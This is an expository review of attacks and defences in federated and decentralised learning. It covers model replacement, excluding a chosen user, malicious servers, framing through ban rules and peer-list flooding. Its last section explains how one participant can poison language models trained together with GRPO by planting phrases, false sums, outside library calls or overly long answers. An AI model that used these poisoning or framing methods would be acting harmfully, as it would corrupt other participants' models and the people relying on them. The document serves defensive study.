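*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic because avoiding detection typically requires privileged access and precise control over aggregation. But the attackers in the 2018 tests had no control over aggregation. Detection is the more serious obstacle, since a value of 64 stands out among values near 4.

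A server that uses secure aggregation to protect privacy cannot see individual contributions, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that secure aggregation makes the attack easier. A server can still limit the length of each contribution without seeing it, as RoFL does. A small enough limit prevents the attacker from replacing the model in one round, but not from shifting it gradually over many rounds.

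Without a limit, a server can speed up the takeover, so decentralised learning is not always the less robust of the two. In a group of nine with no local training, an exact state-override message takes over everyone's model in one round through a server, but the attack needs about ten rounds on the torus to come within 1% of the target. An attacker that simply sends the target every time needs about 40 rounds through a server and about 50 on the torus.

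### One victim, many messages

The case for a server is stronger when the attacker wants to exclude a user. An honest server returns the same model to everyone, so an attacker cannot hold back one user's model while the others improve. Raynal and colleagues conclude that decentralised training is only as robust as its least protected user.

However, a server doesn't guarantee that every user's data will influence the model. If only one user has images of the digit 8, an attacker can remove that user's main contribution by imposing a model that can't read 8s. This also harms everyone else who wanted to read 8s, so it is a much less targeted form of exclusion than the sandtrap attack.

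To test the effect of inconsistent messages, Raynal and colleagues designed what they call the noisy attack. Eight honest users and one attacker trained with plain averaging, either in a complete network or through a server, so the attacker's weight was 1/9 in both cases. In the network, the attacker sent each user a slightly altered copy of that user's own model:

$$m_i=0.95\,x_i+0.05\,z,$$

where every entry of $z$ was a random number between 0 and 0.01. Through the server, it could send only one message, so it used the average honest model in place of $x_i$. Accuracy fell lower in the network than with the server.

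The noise is at most 0.0005 per parameter before averaging, so the echo probably matters more. By returning each user's model to that user, the attacker preserves 0.95/9, or about 11%, of the differences between users, which averaging in a complete network would otherwise erase. Given the same honest models, both versions of the attack change the honest average in almost the same way, so comparing them isolates the effect of inconsistent messages quite well. However, neither version imposes a chosen model or excludes a chosen user.

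The number of attackers a group can tolerate is better evidence. The breakdown bound of Gaucher and colleagues rules out a general guarantee for a complete network once a third of the participants are malicious and can send inconsistent messages. An honest server that takes the median can tolerate any minority of attackers. Inconsistent messages therefore matter most when there are many attackers. One attacker among nine participants is well below both limits.

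This fits a result in the appendix of the 2023 paper, where Raynal and colleagues repeated the noisy attack with two filters: self-centred clipping with the ideal radius, and RFA, which uses the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the received models). In the complete network, accuracy stayed above 75%, very close to the accuracy with a server. In the ring, the users converged to an inaccurate model.

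Raynal and colleagues take this as evidence that filters give decentralised learning no advantage. But the same evidence undermines their claim that even a complete network is strictly less robust than a server. They can still make the weaker claim that a complete network with equal weights is at best as robust as an honest server using the same rule, because an attacker in such a network can send everyone the message it would have sent to the server, and has other options as well. This argument does not apply to sparse networks, where the attacker cannot reach everyone at once.

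### When the server is the attacker

The comparison assumes an honest server. As *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* points out, participants must trust the server to combine their models correctly, and anyone who compromises it can corrupt the joint model. A malicious server needs no cancelling messages, because it can send the target model to everyone or keep sending one user a model that never improves.

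A malicious server can also send inconsistent messages. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) used them to get around secure aggregation in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*. The server sends the intended victim a normal model and gives everyone else parameters that force their gradients to zero. The secure sum then contains only the victim's gradient. The attack works for any number of users, even if the cryptography is perfect.

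That attack targets private data, but a server that can send different models to different users can also exclude one of them. The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* recommends checking that all users received the same model. To do this without trusting the server, users need to compare what they received, which brings back some of the communication between users that the server was meant to replace.

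The choice therefore depends partly on who might be dishonest. With plain averaging, any participant can ruin the result with or without a server, and a server is one more party that can. If a filter withstands one malicious participant, the server may be the only party that can ruin the result alone. Blanchard and colleagues also assumed a reliable server, but noted that running copies of it on several machines would avoid a single point of failure.

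He and colleagues argue that training can drop the trusted server "without significant slowdowns". They base this on their bound for a complete network, which has the same leading term as the bound for a comparable federated method and allows a similar remaining error. The extra terms in their bound matter less as the required accuracy increases.

Their argument is about the number of training rounds, not the amount of traffic. A complete network of 1,000 participants has 499,500 links, compared with 1,000 links to a server. In a sparse network, the bound gets worse as the spectral gap shrinks, so the argument supports replacing a server with a complete network but not with a ring or a dumbbell.

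### Which measures stop which attack

Several measures can remove or reduce the powers that Raynal and colleagues describe. Reliable broadcast forces a participant to send everyone the same message. Private aggregation combines models without revealing them individually. Extra or changing links reduce an attacker's influence over any one user.

None of these is enough by itself to stop an attacker from imposing a model. The fixed-value attacker sends everyone the same target and doesn't need to see anyone's model, so a defence must also limit how much the attacker's message can change the result.

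| Measure | Imposing a chosen model | Excluding a chosen user |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable broadcast with plain averaging | Still possible | Stops the sandtrap attack in a complete network with equal weights |
| Reliable broadcast with a trimmed mean | Limits each step | Keeps honest models close together |
| Private sums | Still possible | Hide the victim's model, but the attacker may be able to pin the victim to another one |
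| Private median | Limits each step | Gives everyone the same model |
| More links among honest users, with clipping | Slows the attack | Weakens the attack |
| Random neighbours in every round | Still possible | Interrupts the attack |

A filter may keep the other users from learning much from a victim whose data are unusual, even when the table shows that the victim still learns from them.

### One message for everyone

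In the standard form of reliable broadcast, each participant tells all the others what it received from the sender, and then accepts a version of the message only if enough others report the same one.

Suppose there are four participants, one of them malicious, and a message is accepted only after three matching reports. The attacker would need six reports to get two versions accepted. The three honest participants supply one each, and the attacker can supply at most one for each version. That makes five, so only one version can be accepted. A further round of confirmations ensures that if one honest participant accepts a message, the others eventually do too.

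*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) combines reliable broadcast with a trimmed mean. The method tolerates $f$ attackers among $n$ participants if $n \geq 3f+1$, so nine participants can tolerate two. It works even if messages arrive late, though honest participants may then combine slightly different sets of vectors. An additional exchange ensures that any two of them share at least $n-f$ vectors.

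With $h$ honest participants, the attackers can move the honest average by at most

$$\frac{4f}{\sqrt h}$$

times the largest distance between two honest vectors. They have no influence if the honest vectors are identical. With one attacker and 100 honest participants, the factor is 0.4, but with eight honest participants it is 1.41.

In a group of nine, this gives a weak guarantee for training. Let $K$ be the largest possible difference between two honest participants' gradients for the same model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues guarantee that the gradient of the average honest loss ends at no more than about $1.41K$. The bound would be tighter, at $7K/8$, if one honest participant trained alone until its own gradient was zero and everyone adopted its model.

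El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the cost on ten machines, with protection against one attacker. They compared the method with a variant that does without reliable broadcast. This variant averages the group of vectors that lie closest together, and needs at least $6f+1$ participants. The table shows how many times fewer updates per second each method completed than plain averaging:

| Model | No broadcast, IID data | No broadcast, differing data | Broadcast, IID data | Broadcast, differing data |
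|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for MNIST | 12.2 | 40.8 | 225.7 | 317.0 |
| ResNet-50, about 23 million parameters | 1.5 | 4.8 | 21.7 | 49.5 |

The slowdown is smaller for the large model because plain averaging already uses most of the bandwidth. El-Mhamdi and colleagues had not optimised their software, so it could be made faster. But even a 20-fold slowdown would be a serious drawback for users who chose decentralised learning for its speed.

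Reliable broadcast also needs far more connections than a ring or torus provides. Digital signatures would not remove the communication overhead, because traffic in systems based on them grows with the square of the number of participants, as He and colleagues note.

### Hiding the models

The sandtrap formula contains the victim's own model, so an attacker that sees only a sum cannot calculate the exact message. It may still be able to exclude the victim another way. If each user computes a separate private sum and the attacker can enter a different value in each, the attacker can keep overwriting the victim's model with a useless one. This requires only an estimate of the honest sum, which the attacker can take from the previous round.

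*Giskard* finds the median of each parameter instead of summing unrestricted values. Each participant answers a series of yes-or-no questions about whether its value is at or below a given threshold. It splits each answer into encoded shares and gives them to a small committee. No small group of committee members can read the answer, but the committee can check that it is either 0 or 1 and add it to the others. More committees combine these counts, and the last one adds random noise and reveals only the total.

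Suppose four honest participants hold 2, 3, 4 and 5, a fifth is malicious, and all values must lie between 0 and 16. Leaving out the noise, the search runs as follows:

1. At least four participants are at or below 8, so the median is no higher than 8.
2. Three honest participants are at or below 4, so the median is no higher than 4.
3. Only one honest participant is at or below 2. Even if the attacker answers yes, the count is two, so the median is above 2.
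4. Two honest participants are at or below 3. The attacker's answer now decides whether the result falls between 2 and 3 or between 3 and 4.

The committees in effect replace an honest server. The attacker can change each count by only one, so it cannot submit 64 or 703. It also cannot give different users different models, since everyone receives the same result.

The proof assumes that fewer than a quarter of the participants are malicious, that the attacker chooses them before the protocol starts, that honest messages arrive within a known time, and that connections are authenticated. A participant may have to communicate with committee members anywhere in the network, so the protocol would not work if users could reach only a few fixed neighbours.

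Its network traffic is a serious obstacle. *Giskard* estimates that, with 10% malicious participants, finding the median of a single parameter in ten search steps creates 392 GB of traffic for the busiest participant in a network of 1,000, and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. Transferring 392 GB takes about 52 minutes at one gigabit per second. Traffic grows in proportion to model size, so a model with only 1,000 parameters would require about 392 TB per training round for the busiest participant in the 1,000-participant network.

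This is still a large improvement on having one committee process everyone's answers, because the busiest participant's traffic grows only about fivefold as the network grows from 1,000 to a million participants, compared with 572-fold for a single committee. In the larger network, 89.5% of that traffic comes from generating the noise, which limits what the published counts reveal about any one participant. A version without the noise would therefore need much less traffic, and might hide enough to prevent exact cancellation.

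The median also works poorly when participants' data is very uneven. In tests with 100 participants, 25 of them malicious, the attackers used the "Fall of Empires" attack, adjusted to push the result as far as possible from the honest average. Accuracy on MNIST was 96% with moderately uneven data but only 18% when about half the participants had at least three-quarters of their images from one class. The attackers could see every honest update, which the protocol would prevent, so they were stronger than real attackers would be. But the results show that hiding models and limiting each answer do not make the median a good rule for participants with very different data.

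### Adding and changing links

He and colleagues recommend adding random links to improve robustness. Added links may slow a takeover or speed it up, depending on who gains them. On the torus, with a clipping radius of 1, the attacker can move the honest average by 0.1 per round. This shift falls to 0.056 if the honest users all connect to one another and the attacker keeps its four links, but rises to 0.111 if the attacker also connects to everyone.

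Extra links give better protection against exclusion when clipping limits how much the attacker can cancel. If a sandtrap attacker can cancel the pull of only one honest neighbour, a victim on the torus is still pulled by two of its three honest neighbours, and a victim in a complete network by six of its seven. Extra links don't help with plain averaging, because the attacker can cancel all the honest pulls by sending a larger message.

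A link also helps little if the filter discards the models sent over it. In He and colleagues' dumbbell network without attackers, one extra link between the groups made both clipping and plain averaging converge faster. With the extra link alone, the three filters that had been stuck at 50% accuracy stayed there. They rose above it only when users also averaged the received models in small random groups before filtering, which made unusual models stand out less.

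An attacker has less influence over a particular victim when neighbours change at random. Suppose each of 101 participants receives models from five randomly chosen others each round. The attacker is among a given victim's five in only 5% of rounds, so the victim can learn normally in the other 95%. Under plain averaging, the attacker can still impose a model because it eventually reaches everyone. Wu and colleagues proved this for a protocol in which randomly chosen pairs exchange models.

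The clipping guarantees of He et al. do not cover changing networks, which they leave to future work. The protection against exclusion also depends on neighbours being chosen truly at random. If the attacker can influence that choice, it may be able to become its victim's neighbour more often, or keep honest participants away from the victim.

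## Excluding a user through banning and peer-selection rules

A sandtrap attacker has to cancel its victim's incoming models in every round. The attacker would have less work if the other participants cut the victim off, and some protocols have rules that could make them do so. Under such rules, participants may ban anyone they catch cheating, refuse models from neighbours they distrust, or pick new neighbours from lists that an attacker can fill with names.

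Banning and peer-selection rules can exclude an honest user when an attacker lies about it or makes it look guilty. They can also exclude an honest user without any attack, if its data are so unusual that its models look suspicious.

### Settling accusations by recalculation

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) presents a protocol for groups that pool their computers to train a large model. All the training data are public, and a public random number determines which examples each participant uses in each step. Anyone can therefore repeat anyone else's calculation, which makes cheating provable.

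1. Every participant calculates a gradient and publishes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the gradient changes. It cannot swap the gradient for another one later without being noticed.
2. The participants cut the gradient into as many parts as there are participants. Each of them collects one part from everybody, combines the copies with a clipping rule, and returns the result.
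3. They draw a random number together, which selects one or more validators and the participants to be checked. Attackers can neither predict nor steer the draw.
4. Each validator repeats the calculation of the participant it is checking, and accuses that participant if the result does not match the hash.
5. Everyone else then repeats the calculation too. They ban the accused if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false.

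The other participants therefore ban anyone who makes a false accusation and keep the accused. This works only if all honest computers get exactly the same result. Participants would also ban an honest member whose faulty graphics card produced a wrong number.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol with 16 participants, seven of them malicious, who trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then cheated in every step. The others had usually banned all seven within another 150 steps. This speed is plausible even with a single validator. At first, the draw picks an attacker to be checked with probability 7/16 and an honest validator with probability 9/15, so about one step in four catches an attacker. Catching all seven takes 37 steps on average.

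Bans also limit how far an attacker can push the model in total, which clipping with a fixed radius cannot do alone. According to Gorbunov and colleagues, if $b$ of $n$ participants send false gradients, they can shift each part of the combined gradient by up to $\tau b/n$ per step, where $\tau$ is the clipping radius. With one validator, a lone attacker that cheats at every step is banned after $n$ steps on average, so it can shift each part by only about $\tau$ in total, regardless of the group's size.

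### Removing a user at the cost of one's own place

An attacker can cheat in ways that only its target can see. For example, it can send its data to everyone except one participant, who then cannot prove that nothing arrived. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore let any participant remove any other without proof, provided that the accuser leaves too. Outsiders cannot tell which of the two is lying, but as long as honest participants use the rule only against attackers, every such removal excludes at least one attacker.

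When an attacker uses the rule against an honest participant, $b-1$ attackers remain among $n-2$ participants. Their share falls as long as they were in the minority:

$$\frac{b-1}{n-2}<\frac{b}{n}\quad\text{if } b<\frac n2 .$$

In the group of 16, the attackers could make up to seven removals:

| Removals | Honest participants left | Attackers left | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 44% |
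| 1 | 8 | 6 | 43% |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 38% |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

However, the share of attackers is a poor measure of the harm. After seven removals, no attackers remain, but the group has also lost seven of its nine honest members and most of its computing power.

With this rule, a single attacker can exclude any one user it chooses, at any time and with certainty, without knowing anything about the models. It can even provoke the victim into making the request by sending it data that do not match the published hash. But the rule bans the attacker along with the victim, so the attacker cannot stay to impose a model or gain an advantage over the victim. It also cannot exclude a second user, because the participants process removals in a fixed order and ignore any that involve somebody they have already banned. In a group of nine, the seven remaining honest participants would continue.

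The attacker could repeat the attack if it could return under a new name. Gorbunov and colleagues propose requiring newcomers to first prove that they have calculated gradients honestly over many steps, so the attacker would need more computing time for each further removal.

The victim's loss is limited because the data are public. It can continue training from the latest joint model, but without the others' computers. Mutual removal would do more damage in a group with private data. Participants there could not settle accusations, because they could not repeat each other's calculations, but mutual removal would still work. An attacker could use it to permanently remove the only user with images of the digit 8 from the group.

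The main experiments include neither kind of framing, since malicious validators never accuse anyone and no attacker sacrifices itself to remove an honest participant.

### Asking a suspect's other neighbours

When data are private, participants need another way to check an accusation. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a system that lets participants compare evidence. It looks for backdoors triggered by a small patch in an image.

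When a participant receives a model, it searches for a patch that makes the model give the same answer for many different images. If it finds one that works on more than half of its test images, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found in the model the sender gave them. It rejects the model if enough of them (one by default) report a similar patch. Neighbours who examine a real backdoor should all find roughly the patch the attacker planted, whereas false alarms depend on each neighbour's own data and should look random.

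After two confirmed rejections in a row, a participant treats the sender as a suspect and refuses its models for up to three rounds. One more confirmed detection in that time makes the ban permanent. Otherwise, the participant trusts the sender again. Each participant keeps its own record, so one neighbour may ban a sender while the others still accept its models.

The main test had 16 participants, two of them attackers, and each participant had three neighbours. The last column of the results below is for an ideal defence that is given the attackers' identities in advance.

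| Data | Backdoor success, no defence | Backdoor success, ARGUS | Accuracy, ARGUS | Accuracy, ideal defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, very uneven | 78.0% | 6.9% | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 72.4% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 99.8% | 0.0% | 72.8% | 73.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 46.9% | 0.0% | 43.3% | 48.2% |

The search for patches is expensive. It made each round 3.7 times as long on FEMNIST and nine times as long on TinyImageNet.

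### Honest models that look poisoned

Biswas and colleagues designed the second opinion for honest users with unusual data. A user whose images are mostly of cats will send models that tend to predict "cat", and a neighbour can mistake this for a backdoor. When participants acted on their own suspicions alone, they rejected 82% of all models on the very uneven version of CIFAR-10. When they also needed confirmation from other neighbours, they rejected 14%, about the share of models that attackers had sent.

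Participants wrongly rejected between 0% and 5% of honest models on CIFAR-10, depending on the network and the attack, and between 27% and 40% on FEMNIST. Biswas and colleagues attribute the difference to random patches resembling each other more on FEMNIST, but they had already raised the similarity threshold to allow for this, so that only 1% of random pairs would pass. Each participant can ask two neighbours, so chance matches should confirm no more than about 2% of false alarms. False alarms on FEMNIST must therefore resemble each other much more than the random patterns used to set the threshold do.

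Such a high rate matters because of the permanent ban. If a participant wrongly detects a backdoor with probability $p$ in each round, independently of other rounds, then the chance that a ban sequence begins in any given round is at most

$$p^2\big(1-(1-p)^3\big).$$

For CIFAR-10, Biswas and colleagues use $p=1.1\%$ and find that a participant has at most a 0.02% chance of banning a given honest neighbour within 50 rounds. With $p=30\%$, which is in the range for FEMNIST, the same model gives a chance of about 97% over the 80 rounds of the FEMNIST test.

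The true figure may be lower, because the published rates may include models that participants refused only because they had already banned the sender. In that case, some of the 27% to 40% comes from permanent bans. Either way, some honest participants probably lost honest neighbours for good. They lost little accuracy on average, perhaps because FEMNIST participants differ mainly in handwriting, so a participant can learn most of what one neighbour offers from another. The average does not show whether any one user lost all its neighbours.

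### Framing a user as a source of backdoors

A malicious neighbour can lie when asked for a second opinion. It can confirm a false alarm about an honest user, or protect a fellow attacker by reporting that nothing is wrong. Suppose a participant asks $w$ others, up to $a$ of whom may lie, and requires $\kappa$ confirmations. Framing by false testimony fails if $\kappa>a$. Honest neighbours can still expose an attacker if $\kappa\le w-a$. Both conditions can hold only if

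$$w\ge 2a+1.$$

In the main test, each suspect had three neighbours, which left two to ask. Withstanding a single liar in both situations requires three. The test required one confirmation, so one liar could frame an honest user.

The false report still has to match the patch that the first participant found. Biswas and colleagues tested false reports, but their attackers sent random patches, which should match only about 1% of the time. A more effective attacker would search the victim's model for a patch, as an honest neighbour does, and report the result. Biswas and colleagues did not test this attack, but it might work well on FEMNIST, where honest neighbours' false alarms often match.

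Requiring more confirmations makes it harder to frame an honest participant, but also harder to catch an attacker. Biswas and colleagues required three confirmations in a complete network of eight participants, four of them malicious. No honest model was wrongly rejected, but participants caught only 16.4% of the malicious models, and the backdoor worked 26% of the time.

An attacker may be able to get a user excluded without lying, by planting a real backdoor in the user's model and waiting for honest neighbours to find it. Requiring many confirmations then gives the user no protection, because the neighbours' reports are true. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that their method may lead participants to ignore an infected honest user for ever, and they intend this because backdoors fade slowly. In one test, 80 rounds after the attacker stopped, the backdoor's success rate had fallen by only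 30 percentage points.

Something close to this happened in another experiment by Biswas and colleagues. One attacker had two malicious neighbours and one honest neighbour, so there was no honest witness to confirm the honest neighbour's suspicions. The backdoor worked 15.8% of the time on this user's model, compared with an average of 5.4% for all honest users. The user's own honest neighbours then recognised the backdoor and rejected the user's models. Biswas and colleagues count this as successful containment. It did protect the rest of the network, but the infected user had done nothing wrong. The attackers were trying to spread the backdoor, so the experiment does not measure how reliably they could have used it to get a chosen user banned.

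A lone attacker whose only neighbour is the victim could try the same thing, because there would be nobody else to ask about it. Biswas and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that every participant has at least one more honest neighbour than the number of confirmations required. They also suggest that participants could one day use a confirmed patch to remove the backdoor from an infected user's model instead of discarding the model, so that the user could continue to contribute.

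### Flooding a user's list of peers

Choosing neighbours at random protects a victim only if attackers cannot influence the choice. This is hard to ensure in a large network because nobody has a complete list of participants. Instead, each participant keeps a short list of names and updates it by exchanging lists with others, a method called random peer sampling. *SecureCyclon* (2023) notes that such protocols are easy to bias because they rely on the participants' cooperation.

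*GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks on peer selection. In both, attackers send out peer lists that name only malicious participants, and send them more often than honest participants send theirs. In a hub attack, the attackers take up far more than their fair share of every user's list. In an eclipse attack, they fill one user's entire list. The victim then receives no honest models whose influence the attackers would need to cancel.

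GRANITE counters flooding by having each participant remember every name it has received. For each place on its list, a participant puts all the remembered names in a new random order and takes the first. Each name counts once, however often it arrives, so attackers gain nothing by repeating theirs. Inventing new names could still help them, a problem Belal and colleagues do not address.

Ignoring repetition also prevents a form of framing. Belal and colleagues describe an earlier protocol in which participants identify hubs by gathering statistics on how well connected others are. An attacker could presumably make a victim look like a hub by repeatedly spreading the victim's name.

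If a participant knows all $B$ malicious names and $C(t)$ of the $H$ honest ones, the expected malicious share of its list is

$$\frac{B}{B+C(t)},\qquad C(t)=H-\big(H-C(0)\big)e^{-\alpha t/H},$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate at which honest names arrive, including repeats. Take a network of 300 with 90 attackers and lists of 20 names. A participant that starts with 42 honest names, about as many as in a random sample of 60, would at first have a list that is 68% malicious. The formula brings this down to 43% after 20 rounds and 31% after 100, close to the attackers' 30% share of the network. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. In the experiments, the malicious share came close to the attackers' share of the network within about 20 rounds.

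Belal and colleagues compared GRANITE with BASALT, an existing protocol for secure peer sampling that keeps no such history. When 30% of the 300 participants were attackers, BASALT left about 60% of the honest participants outside the main connected group after 40 rounds, and training collapsed. GRANITE kept the honest participants connected, and they usually learned almost as well as without an attack. However, one of its two main filters did poorly in one setting.

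These filters come from Gaucher and colleagues. Their worst-case guarantee for clipping would require each participant in this network to have more than 180 neighbours, because all 90 attackers might be among them. GRANITE worked with 20 neighbours, but this is an experimental result rather than a guarantee, and Belal and colleagues have not yet proved that training with GRANITE converges.

### Honest models discarded as a precaution

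A participant cannot know how many attackers are among its randomly chosen neighbours in a given round, so GRANITE sets its filter for an unusually bad draw. If 10% of the names belong to attackers, a list of 20 contains two attackers on average. To underestimate the number of attackers in at most one round in a thousand, the participant treats 12 of the 20 models as potentially malicious. If it discards the 12 that are farthest from its own, it loses at least ten of the 18 honest models in a typical round.

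Much of this loss is avoidable, because GRANITE uses a Chernoff bound, a general formula that overestimates the risk. An exact calculation under the same assumptions gives a limit of seven. With 30% attackers, the formula gives a limit of 19 and the exact calculation gives 13. At a limit of 19, the participant would keep a single model in every round.

A user with unusual data may be on many lists and still have little influence, because its models are far from almost everyone else's. The tests provide only weak evidence of this because the users' data were fairly similar. Belal and colleagues used a Dirichlet parameter of 5 to distribute the data, where lower values mean more uneven data. Biswas and colleagues used 0.25 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. With such mild differences, all the honest participants in the GRANITE tests performed about equally well.

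Belal and colleagues did not measure an attack on a chosen victim. Their formula allows for attackers who concentrate on one user, since it assumes that the user already knows the name of every malicious participant. But it covers only whom the user can hear from, and attackers can also leave the user's name out of every list they send, so that fewer participants ask for the user's model.

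## Steering language models that train on one another's answers

In all the attacks described so far, participants exchange models or gradients, and the attacker works out which numbers to send. Language models can also train together by exchanging text, with each model answering questions and learning from the others' answers. An attacker can send correct answers that contain something extra, which the other models also learn.

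Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) showed in *Hail to the Thief* that one attacker among four participants could steer the others' models. After 40 training iterations, almost all the honest models' answers included a phrase chosen by the attacker.

### Learning from answers that beat the average

The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. A model generates a group of several answers to the same question, and a simple rule gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO then compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\mu$ and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

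$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The result is the answer's advantage. Suppose a model gives four answers to a question whose correct result is 12:

| Final result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | +1 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 |
| 12 | 1 | +1 |
| 15 | 0 | −1 |

The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so training makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been 1.73 and each wrong answer's would have been −0.58. If all four had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

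A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest version of GRPO, which Blagoev and colleagues use, the parameters move in the direction

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat A_i}{|a_i|}\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(a_{i,t}),$$

where $G$ is the number of answers, $|a_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, and $\pi(a_{i,t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ after reading the question and the answer so far. All tokens in an answer share the same advantage. If the third answer in the table also contained an irrelevant sentence, training would reinforce that sentence along with the calculation.

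Training affects unlikely tokens more strongly, because the change in a token's score in the model's output layer is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99%, but 0.999 for one with a probability of 0.1%. A model that trains only on its own answers would almost never write the irrelevant sentence, so it would not reinforce it.

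### Sharing answers

Text is far smaller than a model's parameters, so participants can exchange it over ordinary internet connections. Gensyn, a company that builds networks for decentralised machine learning, runs one such system, RL Swarm. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes a public trial of RL Swarm's method with thousands of volunteers' computers. Participants can use different models because each participant treats a received answer as if its own model had written it, "regardless of how unlikely" that is.

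In a controlled test with eight small language models, taking half of the training answers from other models raised the total reward by 94% compared with training alone. Taking three-quarters from other models raised it by only 68%, and the models' performance fluctuated more.

Amico and colleagues first gave a separate reward for correct formatting but soon dropped it, because the right format spread through the group almost immediately without it. A planted phrase can spread in much the same way, although the program that checked the answers expected the right format, whereas a planted phrase adds nothing to the reward.

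Blagoev and colleagues distinguish two ways of dividing the work. In vertical sharing, each participant picks its own questions and writes all the answers to each. In horizontal sharing, all participants work on the same questions, and each writes some of the answers to every question. Their tests used 32 questions per iteration and 12 answers per question. One attacker among four participants therefore wrote all 12 answers to eight questions under vertical sharing, or three of the 12 answers to every question under horizontal sharing.

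### The attacks and their results

In the four attacks tested, the attacker put an unrelated phrase into the reasoning, made a particular sum come out wrong, called an outside software library that an attacker might control, or sent correct but needlessly long answers.

The models were Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. For three of the attacks, the models solved school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection. For the library attack, they wrote short programs to solve mathematical questions. Each test lasted 100 iterations, and Blagoev and colleagues averaged the results over five runs.

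| Attack | Sharing | Effect on honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated phrase | Horizontal | In almost 100% of answers by iteration 40 |
| False sum | Vertical | Success rate levelled off at about 90% |
| Outside library | Horizontal | Success rate above 50% |
| Long answers | Vertical | Answer length more than doubled |

An attacker could reach more than 60% within 20 iterations. The library attack did worst, partly because many programs needed none of the library's functions.

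The attacker's answer contained a false sum but earned a full reward, because the attacker continued as if it had written the correct sum and reached the right final result. Honest models that learned the false sum did not always do this, and their accuracy fell on questions that required the sum. Rewards also fell considerably under the library attack and slightly under the phrase attack. An honest participant that monitored its own rewards might therefore notice that something was wrong, but not who had caused it.

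The attacker needs correct results to earn rewards. Training datasets usually include them, and participants need them to check one another's answers. Blagoev and colleagues also tested attackers without the correct results, who generated several solutions to each question and assumed that the most common result was correct. The phrase and long-answer attacks worked about as well as before. In Amico and colleagues' design, the sender supplies the reference result along with its answers. Unless receivers check that reference independently, an attacker might be able to get wrong answers rewarded.

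Most of the attacks took longer to succeed on models with 3 billion parameters, but success rates still exceeded 50% after 20 iterations. The long-answer attack was much more effective on these larger models.

### How many poisoned answers it takes

More poisoned answers do not always make the attack stronger, because advantages are relative. If every answer in a group contained the phrase and earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero. Suppose that a share $p$ of the answers are poisoned and correct, and all the others are wrong. Each poisoned answer then has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, and multiplying this by their share gives their combined effect:

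$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

This is largest when half the answers are poisoned, and at one-fifth it is still 80% of the maximum. The effect shrinks when honest models also answer correctly:

| Poisoned share | No honest answers correct | 40% correct | 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The attack is therefore strongest early in training, when the models still get most questions wrong.

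Under vertical sharing, the attacker can fill half of each of its groups with poisoned answers and half with nonsense, which keeps the poisoned answers well above the group's average however well the others answer. Such a group would also pass a filter that Amico and colleagues use to discard answers with an advantage of zero.

The tests fit this account. When the attackers' share became very small, the phrase attack failed under horizontal sharing, while the false-sum attack under vertical sharing weakened only slightly.

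### Checking whether a model could have written the answer

Blagoev and colleagues' defence that needs less computation works when all participants hold the same model. In their tests, the model generated each token from its 50 most likely next tokens. A receiver can therefore run an answer through its own copy of the model once and reject the answer if any token falls outside the top 50.

This check stopped the phrase and library attacks but not the false sum, because the wrong digit was often among the 50 most likely continuations. According to Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief*, a blog post about the study, the check detected only about 20% of answers with the false sum. It was useless against long answers because they came from the shared model itself. The attacker used that model to generate 80 answers to each question and sent the longest of those that earned the highest reward.

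A stricter version would make text generation exactly repeatable, so that anyone who knew the random seed behind an answer could regenerate it and reject anything that differed. Blagoev and colleagues did not build this version. It would probably also have to assign the seeds, since an attacker choosing its own could still try 80 of them and send the longest answer.

The check does not work when participants use different models. An answer that is very unlikely under one model may be normal for another, and keeping a copy of everybody's model would be impractical.

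### Asking another model to judge

The other defence uses a separate language model as a judge. It reads each answer, writes a short criticism and decides whether the answer is acceptable. If the judge rejects the answer, the reward becomes zero. The judge in the main tests had 14 billion parameters, about nine times as many as the models in training.

With the judge in place, the phrase and library attacks failed. The false sum still spread until about iteration 50, after which the honest models unlearned it. The judge did not stop the long answers, which were correct and contained nothing malicious. A length limit would stop them, but it would have to suit the task.

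Blagoev and colleagues also measured how often different judges accepted three kinds of answer:

| Judge | False sum | Unrelated phrase | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| The same, without written criticism | 19.4% | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 7.4% | 38.0% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | 1.2% | 37.0% | 96.0% |

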